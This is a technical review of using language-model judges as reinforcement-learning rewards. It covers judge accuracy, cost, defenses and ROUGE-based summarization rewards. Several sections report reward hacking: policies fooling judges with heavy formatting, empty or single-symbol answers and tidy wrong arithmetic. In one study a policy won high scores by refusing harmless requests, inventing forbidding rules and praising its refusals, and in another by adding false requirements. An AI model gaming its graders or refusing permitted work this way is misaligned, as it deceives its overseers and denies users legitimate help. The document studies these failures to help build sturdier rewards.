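The best language model judges agree with human annotators on more than 90% of short text answers when given the reference answer. An embedding model compares only two texts, but a judge also receives the question, so it can consider how much detail the answer needs.

### How a judge produces a reward

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and used a judge to reward its answers. The calculation takes four steps:

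1. *Extract the answer.* A program takes the text between two answer tags. If the policy gave no answer, the reward is 0.
2. *Fill in the instruction.* The program inserts the question, the reference answers and the policy's answer into a fixed text. It leaves out the policy's reasoning and search results.
3. *Get a verdict.* The judge gives a brief reason and marks the answer correct or incorrect.
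4. *Convert the verdict.* "Correct" becomes 1 and "incorrect" becomes 0.

Most of the instruction deals with borderline cases. The judge should accept paraphrases, small typos, alternative names and equal quantities in different units. It should reject answers that are empty, hedge with words like "maybe", or conflict with the reference. It should not try to answer the question itself.

Some graders, such as the one in SimpleQA Verified, can mark an answer "not attempted" as well as correct or incorrect. A developer who uses such a grader in training has to decide what reward to give a "not attempted" answer. If the reward is 0, the same as for a wrong answer, guessing can raise the policy's reward and never lower it compared with not answering.

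Developers often combine the verdict with other rewards. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Glance-or-Gaze*, trained a model to answer questions about images, using the reward

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{fmt}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the judge's verdict, 0 or 1, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is a score between 0 and 1 for correct formatting, and $\lambda$ sets how much formatting counts. Once every rollout in a group is perfectly formatted, the verdicts alone determine the advantages.

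### A verdict or a score?

A judge can also score answers on a scale, such as 1 to 10, but GRPO can magnify small differences between scores, as it does with cosine similarity. If four correct answers score 7, 7, 7 and 8, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if only the last were right. Scores make more sense when answers can be partly right, like "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler.

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested yes/no judges and scoring judges on short answers such as names and dates. GPT-4o, asked for a yes/no verdict, was right 96.2% of the time. Prometheus-7B, which scores answers from 1 to 5, was right 74.6% of the time, and JudgeLM-33B, which scores from 1 to 10, was right 62.2% of the time.

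This comparison is confounded because the scoring judges are older models than GPT-4o, and the criteria given to Prometheus were about logical reasoning, not about whether the answer matched the reference. A yes/no instruction is also not enough to make a weak judge accurate. CompassJudger-1-7B had one and was right only 65.1% of the time.

### Accuracy on short answers

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of judges. It has 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct answer and one incorrect answer. At least two people checked every label. A quarter of the questions have text answers, and the rest have numbers, mathematical expressions or multiple-choice options.

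Yan and colleagues also made a harder test from answers on which five strong judges split three to two. The table shows accuracy on text answers only. On the standard test, where half the answers are correct, $J = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$.

| Checker | Type | Standard test | $J$ | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | string and math rules | 51.6% | 0.03 | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | prompted judge | 57.6% | 0.15 | 27.4% |
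| Qwen3-1.7B | prompted judge | 79.6% | 0.59 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | prompted judge | 87.6% | 0.75 | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | prompted judge | 89.4% | 0.79 | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 90.8% | 0.82 | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | prompted judge | 91.4% | 0.83 | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | prompted judge | 92.6% | 0.85 | 77.8% |
| xVerify-0.5B | trained judge | 87.2% | 0.74 | 77.8% |
| xVerify-8B | trained judge | 89.2% | 0.78 | 81.7% |

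Math-Verify, a widely used checker for mathematics, did little better than chance on the standard text answers. Its higher score on the hard test is misleading because about 71% of the hard answers are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score quite well. Yan and colleagues attribute the high share of wrong answers to larger models' tendency to accept them. Llama-3.2-3B scored roughly what a judge would get by accepting everything.

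The judges were less accurate when they had to compare text answers by meaning. GPT-4o judged 93.3% of answers correctly when they were specific strings, but only 85.3% when it had to compare meanings. These judges all date from 2024 and 2025, so current models are probably more accurate.

At least above a few billion parameters, larger models are only slightly more accurate judges. Qwen3-4B was only 1.8 points less accurate than Qwen3-235B on the standard text answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared newer versions of the same two models on several sets of answers and found an average difference of 1.4%. The small model was usually stricter, rejecting correct answers whose wording was far from the reference. If it makes the same errors in training, it will push the policy toward the reference's wording, though much less strongly than exact match does.

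*Head-to-Tail* (2024), a test of factual knowledge, supplied the instruction used in that comparison and found that judges and people agreed 98% of the time. But agreement depends heavily on the answers being judged. Most answers to simple factual questions are obviously right or obviously wrong, so a judge can reach 98% agreement without being reliable on the rest.

### Training a model to be a judge

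Chen and colleagues trained a group of models, called xVerify, specifically to judge whether two answers agree. They collected answers from 19 language models on 24 sets of questions, then added reworded versions, such as "the most appropriate answer is B" for "the answer is B". The training set had about 43,000 examples. The smallest xVerify model has only 0.5 billion parameters, but it correctly judged 97.5% of the short answers in their test, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o.

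On the text answers in VerifyBench, GPT-4o scored 90.8% and the trained model scored 87.2%. The trained model may have had an advantage on its own test from learning how its developers label answers. Its VerifyBench score is still high for a model of its size, and well above the 57.6% that Llama-3.2-3B reached without such training.

Those labels also limit what the xVerify results show about free text. The annotation guidelines required strict string matching for concise answers such as names, places and dates. Under that rule, the scientific name "Vermivora chrysoptera" is wrong when the reference is "golden-winged warbler". A judge can therefore do very well on these short answers without being good at recognizing synonyms.

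### Judging without the reference

Without a reference answer, the judge has to know or work out the answer itself. Yan and colleagues removed the references from the standard test and repeated it with 12 models. Across all four answer types, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 92.0% to 74.4% for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-32B, this reduces $J$ from 0.92 to 0.58.

A judge's errors also depend on which model is answering and how hard the problem is. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that saw no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Such a judge may become less useful as the policy improves, but training without reference answers can still work, as it did with the stronger SanSi judge.

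A reference doesn't help if it is wrong. Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find training questions that were ambiguous or had incomplete or incorrect references, and this filtering removed 62% of the original set.

### When a string rule is more accurate

Judges don't always beat rules. Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500:

| | String rule | Judge |
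|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 0% | 33.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| $J$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The judge made more errors of both kinds. If only one rollout in ten is correct, 78% of its rewards go to wrong answers.

Other judges do better in mathematics. On VerifyBench's numerical answers, GPT-4o was right 94.8% of the time and Math-Verify 85.6%. Some model-based checkers lean toward rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a test in which AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Developers therefore need to measure both error rates for their particular judge and task.

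The case for a judge is stronger when answers are ordinary text, because rules reject so many correct ones. In Feng and colleagues' test, exact match rejected 42% of correct short answers. Its $J$ was 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a judge with Cai and colleagues' error rates, but a judge as accurate as Qwen3-4B on VerifyBench would reach 0.75.

### Training with a judge instead of F1

Wan and colleagues tested whether a judge is also a better reward than token F1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from three standard collections and gave it tools to search the web and read pages. One version's reward was token F1, and the other's was a score of 0 or 1 from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive judge. They trained each version three times and tested it on 1,176 questions from ten collections, using the more expensive Gemini-2.5-Flash to decide which answers were correct.

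The judge-trained model did substantially better than the F1-trained model for most of training, though Wan and colleagues show this advantage only as learning curves. The F1-trained model answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly, and their best model answered 71.1%. Not all of that gain came from the judge, because the best model also used a different training method called RLOO, better training questions, and a way to recover from errors during testing. The error recovery alone added 1.2 points.

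The F1 scores had the kinds of errors that Bulian and colleagues had found. "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 against the reference "2 June 1943", while "Boycott" scored 0 against "their nations boycotted games".

Measuring success with a judge avoids the bias toward reference wording that affected earlier comparisons of exact match and F1, but it may introduce another bias because the training and test judges were both Gemini models. If they shared a weakness, the judge-trained policy could have benefited from it in both training and testing. Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, which makes a large bias unlikely. In the *Glance-or-Gaze* experiments, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied both the training reward and the test results, so a weakness in it would be even harder to notice.

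Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with the even cheaper GPT-5-Nano made no clear difference. Wan and colleagues conclude that comparing a short answer with a reference is simple enough for inexpensive models. Their test, which excluded ambiguous questions, supports this for concrete questions with few valid answers.

### Why a more accurate judge may add little

On the mathematics problems in Chen and colleagues' test, the larger xVerify models were right about 96% of the time, and Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi report that when the two served as rewards, xVerify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

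This is probably partly because the policy can learn the format that Math-Verify requires and so avoid many of the rejections. The fixed test answers came from models that had not adapted to Math-Verify, so they made it look worse than it was in training.

If the remaining errors are random, removing them may mainly save training time. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, although a mistake on an answer the policy never writes doesn't affect training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

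A judge can still be too weak to use. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with several different judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An accuracy of 81% on the standard test corresponds to a $J$ of 0.62, so random errors alone should only have slowed learning. The weaker judges' errors were probably systematic, or more common on the policy's own answers than in the test.

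The judge's size can matter more on harder tasks. Deciding whether a program works, for example, is much harder than deciding whether two names refer to the same bird. Gupta and Joshi report that in Plesner and colleagues' experiments on Python problems, the policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Even a judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may be easy to fool once training changes what the policy writes.

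### Several judges can share a mistake

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors less than it would if the judges were independent, because they tend to be wrong about the same answers. If nine judges each made independent errors on 10% of answers, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. In another study, a different method beat majority voting on most tests, but neither study used its method in reinforcement learning.

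Agreement between two judges can overstate how accurate they are, because both can make the same mistake. Wan and colleagues' two Gemini judges agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. The researchers examined the 28 disagreements by hand and found that the cheaper model was wrong in 15, 11 of them because it was too strict, and the more expensive model was wrong in 13. Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal answers that both models misjudged.

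Training one judge on another's verdicts can also pass on errors. GPT-4o labelled the xVerify training examples twice, with different instructions. People then reviewed the harder mathematics problems and any example on which the two verdicts differed. If GPT-4o made the same mistake on a short answer both times, the mistake stayed in the training data.

### Instructions and cost

The wording of a judge's instructions can change its verdict. Suppose the reference is "golden-winged warbler" and the policy answers "maybe a golden-winged warbler". Wan and colleagues tell the judge to reject uncertain answers. Chen and colleagues don't, so a judge following their instructions would probably accept this one. They do tell the judge to count only the final answer when an output contains several, and to mark an unclear final answer incorrect, so "golden-winged or blue-winged warbler" should fail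 under both sets of instructions. In training, these rules determine whether the policy learns to express doubt or to list guesses.

Telling the judge to reason before giving its verdict has had little effect on its accuracy with short answers. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6% on Chen and colleagues' main test and lowered it from 97.5% to 97.4% on a second one. It also raised the cost of grading all 6,122 answers in the main test, which include other types, from $13.09 to $20.15. At the lower price, grading the more than five million answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have cost about $11,000.

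A small judge that writes only its verdict is much faster than one that also writes an explanation. In Chen and colleagues' timings, xVerify-0.5B took 39 seconds to judge 200 short answers, while Auto-J-13B, which writes a critique before giving a score, took 47 minutes. Yan and colleagues point out that a judge that generates text can need about as much computation as producing the rollouts.

Developers sometimes choose a reward for its speed. *Reasoning about Intent* used a judge to measure its results but kept token F1 as the training reward, because F1 was much faster and still trained the policy effectively. Developers can also use the judge only for answers that a fixed rule can't check. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniDoc*, trained a model that lists the relevant pages of a long document and then answers a question about them. A fixed rule checks the page numbers, and a judge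 grades the free-text answer.

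## How do models learn to please a judge without being right?

Policies have won a judge's approval with heavy formatting, empty answers, and wrong answers that look right. Researchers usually noticed because a second measure of correctness did not rise with the reward. In one study the second measure rose too, and they found the problem only by reading the answers.

### Formatting that raised the score

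In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Jinyan Su (2026) describes a case that arose by accident. Su wanted to train models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or factual questions. Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, 16 GRPO runs in total. For factual questions, GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and labelled it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and only "correct" earned a reward.

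Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. After about 400 steps, its judged accuracy jumped from roughly 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, which Su used only for testing. Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught the model the answers to SimpleQA, but the same judge graded both, so the model may have learned to write answers that the judge would accept whether or not they were right.

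Su then took 150 SimpleQA questions and checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its main words.

| Model | Contains the reference | Judge accepts | Accepted answers that lack the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
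| Qwen3-8B, trained only on HotpotQA | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

At the end of training, the judge accepted 50.7% of the model's responses on HotpotQA, and 16.0% contained the reference. Su doesn't explain why these figures are so far below the 95% in the training curves.

A string check like this one misses correct answers that are worded differently, but that can't explain the gap. About 40 of the suspicious model's accepted answers didn't contain the reference answer, compared with only one or two for the other three models in the table.

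The judge's verdicts were largely consistent, so averaging repeated verdicts would not have helped. When GPT-4o graded the same responses five more times, it accepted 32% to 34% of the SimpleQA responses each time, and at least 95% of responses got the same verdict in every round.

The model had changed its style and begun to write long responses with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up section of background information.

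To test whether the style was responsible, Su used GPT-4o to add this kind of structure to the models' responses without changing the answers, and had the judge grade them again. Models that hadn't learned the style gained 7 to 13 points. The model that had learned it gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, the other models gained 12 to 17 points, while the model that had learned the style lost 1 to 5.

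This suggests that GPT-4o favors structured answers, whoever writes them. However, a language model that rewrites an answer may also correct it, and Su reports no second check for the reference answers. Such corrections could also explain the larger gains with GPT-5, which probably knows more of the answers.

Su later replaced the judge's long instructions, which included worked examples and rules for borderline cases, with a five-line prompt to decide only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su has done many more runs since and seen no reward hacking. But the new judge also has two possible verdicts instead of three and no randomness in its output, so it isn't clear which change mattered, if any did. Reward hacking was also rare with the old judge. If it affected one run in 16, the chance of seeing none in 20 more runs would still be over 25%.

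A more direct defense is to show the judge only a short extracted answer, as Wan and colleagues did. Headings and background sections outside the answer tags then can't affect the verdict. Su didn't test this. It works only if the policy can't move the same material inside the tags, so it probably also needs a length limit. It doesn't help when the answer itself is long.

Judges also reward length in other tasks. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers about 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a judge with 3 billion parameters to reward realistic dialogue replies. The policies learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns and pad replies with several alternatives in parentheses. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. The same replies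 were less successful with Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but no policy had trained against it, so its own weaknesses remained untested.

### Answers without content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single punctuation mark or the opening words of a solution, even when the judges have the reference answer. They discovered this when a training run collapsed and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of those responses became the same empty opening.

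Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure develop. They compared the small judge that had done better than rules alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a version they had trained on about 20,000 examples of judging. On a fixed set of answers, the trained version recovered 62% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, compared with 49% for the original, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 68%.

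During reinforcement learning, they regularly had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. With the trained judge, the reward shot up after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The same thing happened with two other sets of training questions:

| Training questions | Test score, rule alone | Test score, rule and trained judge | Step at which reward and check parted |
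|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.6 | about 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | about 400 |
| General science | 41.4 | 35.9 | about 200 |

The mathematics scores come from the best point in each run, before the worst of the decline. On DeepScaleR, the judge without extra training showed no such split. In science, the policy ended slightly below the 36.4 it scored before training.

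Most of the answers that fooled the trained judge were single symbols or long strings of random characters. In its written reasoning for one example, the judge interpreted a lone symbol as the reference number and concluded that the two answers matched. The judge received only the extracted answer, so extraction doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

### Which weakness does a policy find?

It is odd that the judge without extra training survived, because it had similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more exact explanation. A policy can learn an empty answer only if it sometimes writes one and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call *exposure*:

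$$\text{rewarded empty answers per step} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per training step, $p$ is the share of rollouts with a particular kind of empty answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of 256 rollouts contain that kind of answer and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the policy is rewarded for it about three times per step.

Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges on mathematics problems. In 12 of them, the policy learned to exploit the judge. It always began with the kind of empty answer that had the highest exposure, although in 6 of the 12 runs the judge accepted another kind more often. No kind with an exposure below about 1.9 rewards per step took over in these runs.

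The seven judges included the original and trained versions of Huang and colleagues' model. The trained version accepted one common kind of empty answer on 63% of problems and another on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the trained version in all three runs and still exploited the original in one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When correct answers are rare, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only rollout in its group to earn a reward, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

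However, the researchers' policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely exploited the judge on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fitted any of the 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer they studied, so they added examples of such answers to an earlier stage of training. Without these examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiments are good evidence about which weakness a policy will exploit first, but they don't show how often policies find one unaided.

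### Defenses against empty answers

Blocking each known kind of empty answer with a rule isn't enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind that a policy had exploited and repeated the run, the policy exploited another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

Training the judge to reject empty answers works better, at least on known examples. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples of judging. Without either kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of empty answers on average. Training on the ordinary examples alone reduced this to 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. Adding the truncated solutions reduced the average to 0.1% and the worst case to 2.9%, and the resulting judge was 94.5% accurate on VerifyBench. Most of the improvement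 therefore came from the ordinary examples. The truncated solutions mainly helped with the empty answers that still fooled the judge, which are the ones a policy would learn to produce.

Zhao and colleagues didn't use their judge in reinforcement learning, but Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tested such a defense in training. The defense was to search for empty answers that a judge accepted, then train the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong answers that earned a reward fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen across two datasets disappeared. A new search still found answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A stronger or longer-trained policy might find them too.

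Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the question out of the judge's instructions. This lowered the share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 88% to 0% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on questions that call for general reasoning. The method is poorly suited to free text, because the judge needs the question to grade the answer.

Another option is a judge that works as a classifier, returning a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested judges on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer across 471 problems. Their own trained judge, which writes its reasoning first, accepted 18.8% of these answers, while two versions of the classifier xVerify accepted 0.1% and 0.4%. When they used the larger version in reinforcement learning, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's check for 550 steps. No policy exploited xVerify in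 Lyu and colleagues' experiments either.

Huang and colleagues suggest that an answer has more opportunities to mislead a judge that writes out its reasoning, as with the symbol that the judge took for a number. But General-Verifier also writes out its reasoning, and a policy trained with it reached 60.6 on the Skywork-OR1 questions with no sign of hacking, even though the judge accepted 7.7% of the 13 kinds of answer.

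A newer judge model does not reliably reject empty answers. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted a particular empty answer on 84.7% of problems, while the other accepted each of their 14 test answers on at most 1.5%.

### Wrong answers that look right

Judges that see no reference answer are open to a different kind of hacking. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each grade-school math problem and judged them without seeing the references. Zhou then trained it on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected, and used exact match with the references only to check the results.

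The model had to answer without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded exact match instead and changed nothing else, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the widening gap between acceptance and accuracy.

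These were not tricks of format. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, and they were tidy solutions with mistakes in the arithmetic. They also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
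| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Using the three-judge panel as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy $a$ is

$$(1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

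which can never exceed $1 - a$. A policy that is usually right therefore has little room to mislead. When the model could reason at length, about 84% of its answers were correct and the gap after training was only 9 points. This may be one reason why training with the stronger SanSi judge succeeded.

Zhou's most effective defense was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had little effect, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to state its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases the judge's own calculation toward it.

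Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and a program compared the two answers. Over three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The defense prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

The method only works if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to a solution first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs two answers that a program can compare. If the policy names a bird "Vermivora chrysoptera" and the judge's own answer is "golden-winged warbler", we are back to the original problem of deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing.

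Reward hacking wasn't inevitable even in this set-up. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

### When the second judge is fooled too

GPT-4o's grades exposed the hacking in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but a second judge can share the first one's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which used open-ended requests, such as short essays, that have no reference answer. They treated the 0-to-9 scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict them. They then used these smaller models as judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

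Some of the smaller judges returned only a score. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect, and how the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
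| 14B, score only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons first, no imitation | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons first, imitates gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasons first, imitates gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | kept rising |

A judge's agreement on fixed answers didn't predict how training would turn out. Every policy trained with a score-only judge of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters eventually got nearly perfect scores from that judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, though this took longer with larger judges.

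When policies were trained with the last two judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, but at least one policy had stopped doing what users asked. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from this policy, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B. In every answer, it refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade the request, and added a note praising its own refusal.

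The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two models' answers in the widely used Arena-Hard test. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but 39.1% on the harder general requests. A policy trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. Its answers added false requirements to the user's request, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as real.

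The judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had probably picked up some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one of them could also fool gpt-oss-120b. A judge's teacher is therefore a poor choice for checking that judge.

Policies exploited all of the score-only judges, which also limits the case for classifiers. Like xVerify, those judges gave a verdict without written reasoning. But xVerify has an easier task, because it compares a short answer with a reference instead of rating the quality of a whole response. That may explain its resistance to empty answers as much as the lack of written reasoning does.

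Liu and colleagues had included rules against manipulative answers in the instructions for the large judge, gpt-oss-120b, from the start, based on what policies wrote in early trials. After they found the false refusals, they rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

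## What does summarization show about rewarding longer text?

Researchers trained summarizers with reinforcement learning years before GRPO existed, and they often asked people to rate the results. A summary can be worded correctly in far more ways than a name or a date, so these experiments show how different rewards affect longer text. Rewarding overlap with a reference summary produced broken sentences. Rewards learned from human preferences tended to favor longer summaries, and a reward for agreeing with the source led models to leave out details.

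### How ROUGE works

Most of the early experiments used a family of measures called ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) as an automatic way to grade a summary against summaries written by people. Three versions matter here:

- ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share.
- ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words that they share.
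- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Researchers usually turn the count into an F1 score the same way as for token F1, by doubling the number of matching units and dividing by the total number of units in the two texts.

Suppose the reference is "Heavy rain closed the bridge on Monday" and the policy writes "Heavy rain closed the bridge on Sunday". The sentences share six of their seven words, so ROUGE-1 is 12/14, or 0.86. They share five of their six pairs of neighboring words, so ROUGE-2 is 10/12, or 0.83. The table adds a correct paraphrase and a scrambled sentence.

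| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain closed the bridge on Sunday | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| The bridge shut on Monday after a downpour | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Bridge the Monday on rain closed heavy | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The summary with the wrong day scores higher than the correct paraphrase on all three measures. ROUGE-1 also gives the scrambled sentence a perfect score because it ignores word order. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L give it a lower score, but they don't measure whether a sentence is grammatical or complete.

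### Higher ROUGE, worse summaries

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE-L as a reward. They started with a model that had learned to predict people's summaries of news articles word by word. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words at random and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely otherwise. The other summary's score served as the baseline, much as the group mean does in GRPO.

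They also trained a version that combined this reward with ordinary word prediction. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10. ROUGE scores here range from 0 to 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

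The model trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE scores and the worst human ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It still scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the other two models' summaries of that article, probably because fragments can match words in the reference summary without forming a sentence.

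When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

Adding word prediction made the summaries readable again because it pushed the model toward sentences that people write, but the summaries could still contain factual errors. The combined model's summary of the same race called the driver Jenson Button a team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", although the article was comparing two other drivers over 11 races. The raters scored readability and relevance, so their ratings don't measure how often such errors occurred.

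### Learning the reward from people

ROUGE became popular because it ranks summarization systems reliably when researchers average it over many documents. But reinforcement learning needs a score that distinguishes good summaries of a single document from bad ones. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ROUGE does this, using human quality ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Cosine similarity between embeddings did little better, at 0.31.

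Böhm and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference. It gives each summary a score $r$, and the scores of two summaries determine the probability that A is better than B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Training raises this probability for pairs in which people rated A higher. On summaries not used in training, the network's correlation with the human ratings was 0.505.

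Replacing ROUGE-L with this learned reward in an existing summarizer lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale of 1 to 3. The learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and ROUGE for 15%. Six summaries contained redundant sentences with ROUGE, compared with two with the learned reward.

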